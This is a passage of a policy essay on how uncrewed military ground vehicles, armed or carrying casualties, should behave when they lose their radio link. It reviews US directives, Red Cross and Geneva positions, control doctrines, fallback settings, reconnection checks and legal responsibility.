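This rule stopped the weapon from finding new targets, but it did not stop it from attacking a target the operator had chosen before the radio link was lost. That is sensible for a missile that reaches its target in seconds, but a ground robot may be out of contact for an hour, and a soldier the operator selected as a target may have surrendered in the meantime.

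The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive, omits the earlier document's explicit instruction to plan for link loss. The change is smaller than it looks because a semi-autonomous weapon must still be one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. If a robot's gun were meant to choose its own targets after a link loss, it would count as an autonomous weapon, and three senior officials would normally have to approve it before development and again before fielding. The 2012 directive also allowed exceptions with senior approval.

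Two definitions in the 2023 text partly replace it. "Failure" includes degraded communications and jamming, and an "operator-supervised" weapon is one whose operator can step in and end an attack, even after a failure. Together they suggest that a weapon nobody can stop after a link loss is not operator-supervised unless it stops itself. This is an interpretation, and a manufacturer could reply that the definition describes the weapon's design, not every minute of its mission.

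The 2023 directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from senior review, including those that defend unmanned vehicles by targeting equipment. A gun mounted on a supply robot to shoot at FPV drones could qualify. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this exemption made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

Neither version of the directive applies to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the empty supply vehicle or the evacuation robot. It is less clear whether it covers a remotely driven bomb. The 2023 text also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, which arguably includes such a bomb, but nobody is guiding it once the link has failed.

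Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new definition of an autonomous weapon omits the word "human" before "operator", but the omission is harmless because the glossary defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch also wanted the Pentagon's reviews to be transparent, but there has been little progress. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the reviewers require after a link loss.

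The text may soon change again. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised version seems to be public. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to ask how it would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

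According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate's draft defence bill is more specific than the House version, which leaves more to the Pentagon. When the article was published, it was uncertain whether the proposed rules would pass.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the definitions. CSIS would define a weapon system as the whole chain from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon's review could then cover the radio link between an armed robot and its operator, which would be an improvement, though restoring the 2012 sentence would be simpler.

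US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, is moving towards less direct human control. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements assume that the human and the machine are in contact.

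### Other states, the Red Cross and the Geneva talks

Other countries' standards are less detailed. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, collects some of them. Britain's defence ministry requires "appropriate human oversight", and its wider doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, and for clear human responsibility. None of these phrases makes clear whether a decision made an hour before the link is lost still counts as oversight.

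In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand and predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Under these rules, a robot could never choose a person as a target. It could fire by itself at drones, but only while somebody was able to switch the gun off, so in practice the gun would have to switch off when the link was lost.

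States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Hepworth and colleagues note that the group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to The Cove, 42 states told the group in a joint statement in September 2025 that they considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

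The group had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to finish. It works by consensus, so a single state can block a text, and Russia has long maintained that existing law is enough. The group can only make recommendations, and its 2026 sessions produced no binding rules, including on link loss. Even a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not apply to an unarmed vehicle returning after losing its radio link.

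### Approval in advance or freedom within the commander's intent

No clear rule sets how much a vehicle may do while it is out of contact, so armies have to decide. The two main positions are, confusingly, both called "meaningful human command".

Kate Devitt introduced the term "advance control directives" in 2023. Hepworth and colleagues summarise her proposal as lists of well-bounded actions that a system may carry out in various scenarios. The directives are modelled on advance care directives in medicine, in which patients set down what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. Applied strictly, such a directive would let an unreachable ground robot do only simple things that a person has approved, such as stopping, retracing its route or driving to a rally point.

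The best argument for this position is that other people can predict what the vehicle will do. Troops along the route know where it may appear, and testers can run separate trials of each approved action. If something goes wrong, an investigator can find out who approved the action. The weakness is that nobody can foresee every situation. Even five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark or whether a casualty is on board, combine into 32 situations, and a commander in a hurry will not think through all of them.

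Hepworth and colleagues would give the vehicle more freedom. They start from mission command, an approach with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits and subordinates choose how to achieve it. If control depends on a permanent link, the enemy can attack that link, whereas a vehicle that has its commander's intent can keep working without it. Armies already handle responsibility this way when they send out a lieutenant who may lose radio contact. An intent also covers unexpected situations better than a list does.

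The comparison with a lieutenant has limits, some of which Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge. Mutual trust does not apply to a machine, so a commander can have confidence in it only within tested bounds. In an earlier study, Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines can work with a commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all three answers to "yes", partly on the basis of a fictional evacuation that they wrote themselves. Such a story can show that the idea is coherent, but not that a machine can carry it out. They also list communication between commander and robot as one of three main requirements, although the concept is supposed to work when communication fails.

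### Testing both on the wounded soldier

In the fictional evacuation, an unmanned vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. It offers the commander three routes:

- a fast one across open ground
- a partly covered one, which may be blocked by debris
- a well-hidden one that is steep, slow and hard on the battery.

The commander picks the second option and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5% to the travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

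The vehicle first slows down because it is raising dust, which adds 2% to 3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through at first, so the vehicle takes the detour without approval. The message arrives when the vehicle is partway round, and the commander approves.

If the journey takes an hour, the limit is 3 minutes and the detour takes 4.2, so the vehicle exceeds its limit by just over a minute. Few people would want it to leave a soldier beside a fallen tree to avoid that small excess. But the paper's example is an easy case, because the soldier is stable, the detour is short and the commander agrees afterwards. If the commander had refused, the vehicle would already have started the detour.

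A vehicle limited to approved actions might do worse. Suppose it has driven 200 m into the dead spot at 6 km/h. Driving back into radio range for approval takes two minutes and returning to the tree takes another two, about as long as the detour. Stopping to wait for a link could take much longer.

Whether to ask depends on what the commander may know:

ask if chance of a useful warning × harm avoided > harm from the delay.

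Suppose each minute of delay lowers the soldier's chance of survival by one percentage point, so that asking lowers it by four, and driving over a mine would reduce it by 50. Asking is then worthwhile if there is more than an 8% chance (4 ÷ 50) that the commander would warn the vehicle of a mine on the detour. That chance may be small in the story, but it could easily be higher on the Pokrovsk front, where the Bizon's passenger had stepped on a mine.

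Travel time is a poor limit on its own, because a 7% detour could lead along a road or through a minefield. The Bizon's crew also knew how many drones were in the air. A robot instructed to save the soldier's life and avoid delay might have driven on under the drones, unless it could detect them itself.

Approval in advance is the better basis for today's vehicles, but the fallen tree example shows that a single limit is not enough. The commander needs to set one limit beyond which the vehicle must request approval and another that it must never cross. For example, the vehicle might have to request approval for a detour of over 5%, take one of up to 15% if nobody replies within a minute, and never leave ground that a person has checked. These rules would have got the soldier round the tree if a checked track had been available. They use the idea of intent from Hepworth and colleagues, but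 people set the outer limit. More freedom could be justified later for hazards that trials have shown the vehicle can detect.

### Before the link fails

Crews can put most of this into practice with a short list of settings for each mission:

| Load | Fallback | Preparation | Check before control resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Last point of contact, then a waiting point | Low speed, and a bumper that stops the vehicle on contact | Picture and position |
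| Wounded soldier | Towards medical help, within the approved limits | Separate radio and stop switch for the soldier | The soldier's condition, then the route |
| Explosives | Stop away from people | Fuze that makes itself safe | Proof that the fuze is safe |
| Loaded gun | Stop, or return with the barrel away from friendly troops | Firing circuit that opens when the link fails | People near the vehicle and in the line of fire |

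The software should not start a mission until someone has chosen what the vehicle will do if it loses the radio link. A default is dangerous because a setting that suits an empty vehicle, such as automatic return, could bring one loaded with explosives back to the crew.

A safe state for a weapon should be physical as well as digital, with a switch that cuts power to the firing circuit. It should take effect at the first timeout, not when the vehicle starts back. The gun should not re-arm automatically when the link returns. With a link like the one on the casualty run near Kharkiv, which dropped about every 26 seconds, the operator would have to re-arm the gun constantly, which is a good reason not to send an armed vehicle out with such a link.

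Friendly troops need to know that the vehicle may return with no one controlling it. Ukrainian drone units already hunt Russian ground robots, so they may well attack a friendly one that arrives unannounced. The simplest remedy is to give units along the route the vehicle's description, its possible return routes and the hours in which it may use them. A light would help at night, but the enemy can see it too, and night-vision equipment can reveal even an infrared one. A radio transponder that answers only a coded request reveals less, although any transmission may be detectable.

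Correct identification does not prove that the vehicle is safe, because an enemy who captured it could send it back with an explosive charge on board. A drone should inspect the vehicle at the waiting point before it comes near the crew.

### When the link returns

After the radio link is lost, the first station to contact the vehicle may not be its operator's. One aim of the 2012 directive was to keep unauthorised parties from gaining control of a weapon, and a supply robot needs the same protection. The vehicle should accept commands only from a station with the right cryptographic key.

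When the radio link returns, the vehicle should stand still, if that is safe, until the operator has looked at a live picture. A time stamp on the picture shows that it is not a frozen frame from before the loss. The joystick should be in neutral so that the vehicle does not lurch forward on an old command. The operator confirms the vehicle's position and load before taking over. These checks may take half a minute, but drivers need about that long to steer steadily after a takeover anyway. Under fire, the operator should be able to skip the checks, except those on a weapon.

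A log makes it possible to reconstruct what happened while the vehicle was out of contact. It should record the last command, the fallback and who chose it, the vehicle's speed and position, what its sensors detected, and every decision the software made. Storage is not a problem because one 100-kilobyte picture per second for half an hour takes up 180 megabytes.

Keeping the log secret is harder, because an enemy who captures it can see where the vehicle has been. The vehicle can encrypt its pictures so that only the crew's computer can read them, but it must be able to read its own route in order to follow it. The stored route should therefore end at the waiting point, not at the crew's van.

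### Who is responsible for an injury

Suppose a returning supply robot runs over somebody lying on the track. Some writers on military robots fear a "responsibility gap" in such cases, because no person controlled the machine at the time. Hepworth and colleagues reply that there is always a chain of human decisions leading to its use. They are right about this, but a chain has many links, and an investigator has to find out which one failed:

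| Finding | Who has to answer first |
|---|---|
| The crew chose a return through a place where they knew people were sheltering | The operator, and the commander who approved the mission |
| The crew warned the unit on the route, but its soldiers never heard | The unit's own commander |
| The obstacle sensor failed in conditions that it should have coped with | The manufacturer, and the officials who accepted the vehicle |
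| The vehicle had no obstacle sensor, and the army knew this | Whoever approved its use near people |
| Somebody changed the software without testing it again | Whoever made or ordered the change |

Several of them may share responsibility. The 2023 US directive likewise requires appropriate care from everyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The same principle applies to the unarmed robot in this example, although the directive does not cover it.

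Legal liability is narrower. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so a civilian's claim would normally be against the state rather than the operator. A criminal case is less likely, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and most accidents on a return journey would involve carelessness at worst. Command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, does not apply either, because it concerns human subordinates and a robot cannot commit a crime. A careless operator or commander could still face military discipline.

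Manufacturers may be well protected from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A manufacturer that delivered a robot without obstacle detection, exactly as ordered, could probably rely on this in an American court. Responsibility would then lie with the people who wrote the order.

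Hepworth and colleagues want to hold the military unit as a whole accountable. That suits training and compensation, but it can mean that no individual has to explain what happened. A default setting carries the same risk. The engineer may have meant it only for testing, the official may have assumed crews would change it, and the crew may not have known it existed. The mission record should therefore name the person who chose the fallback, even if that person only kept the default.
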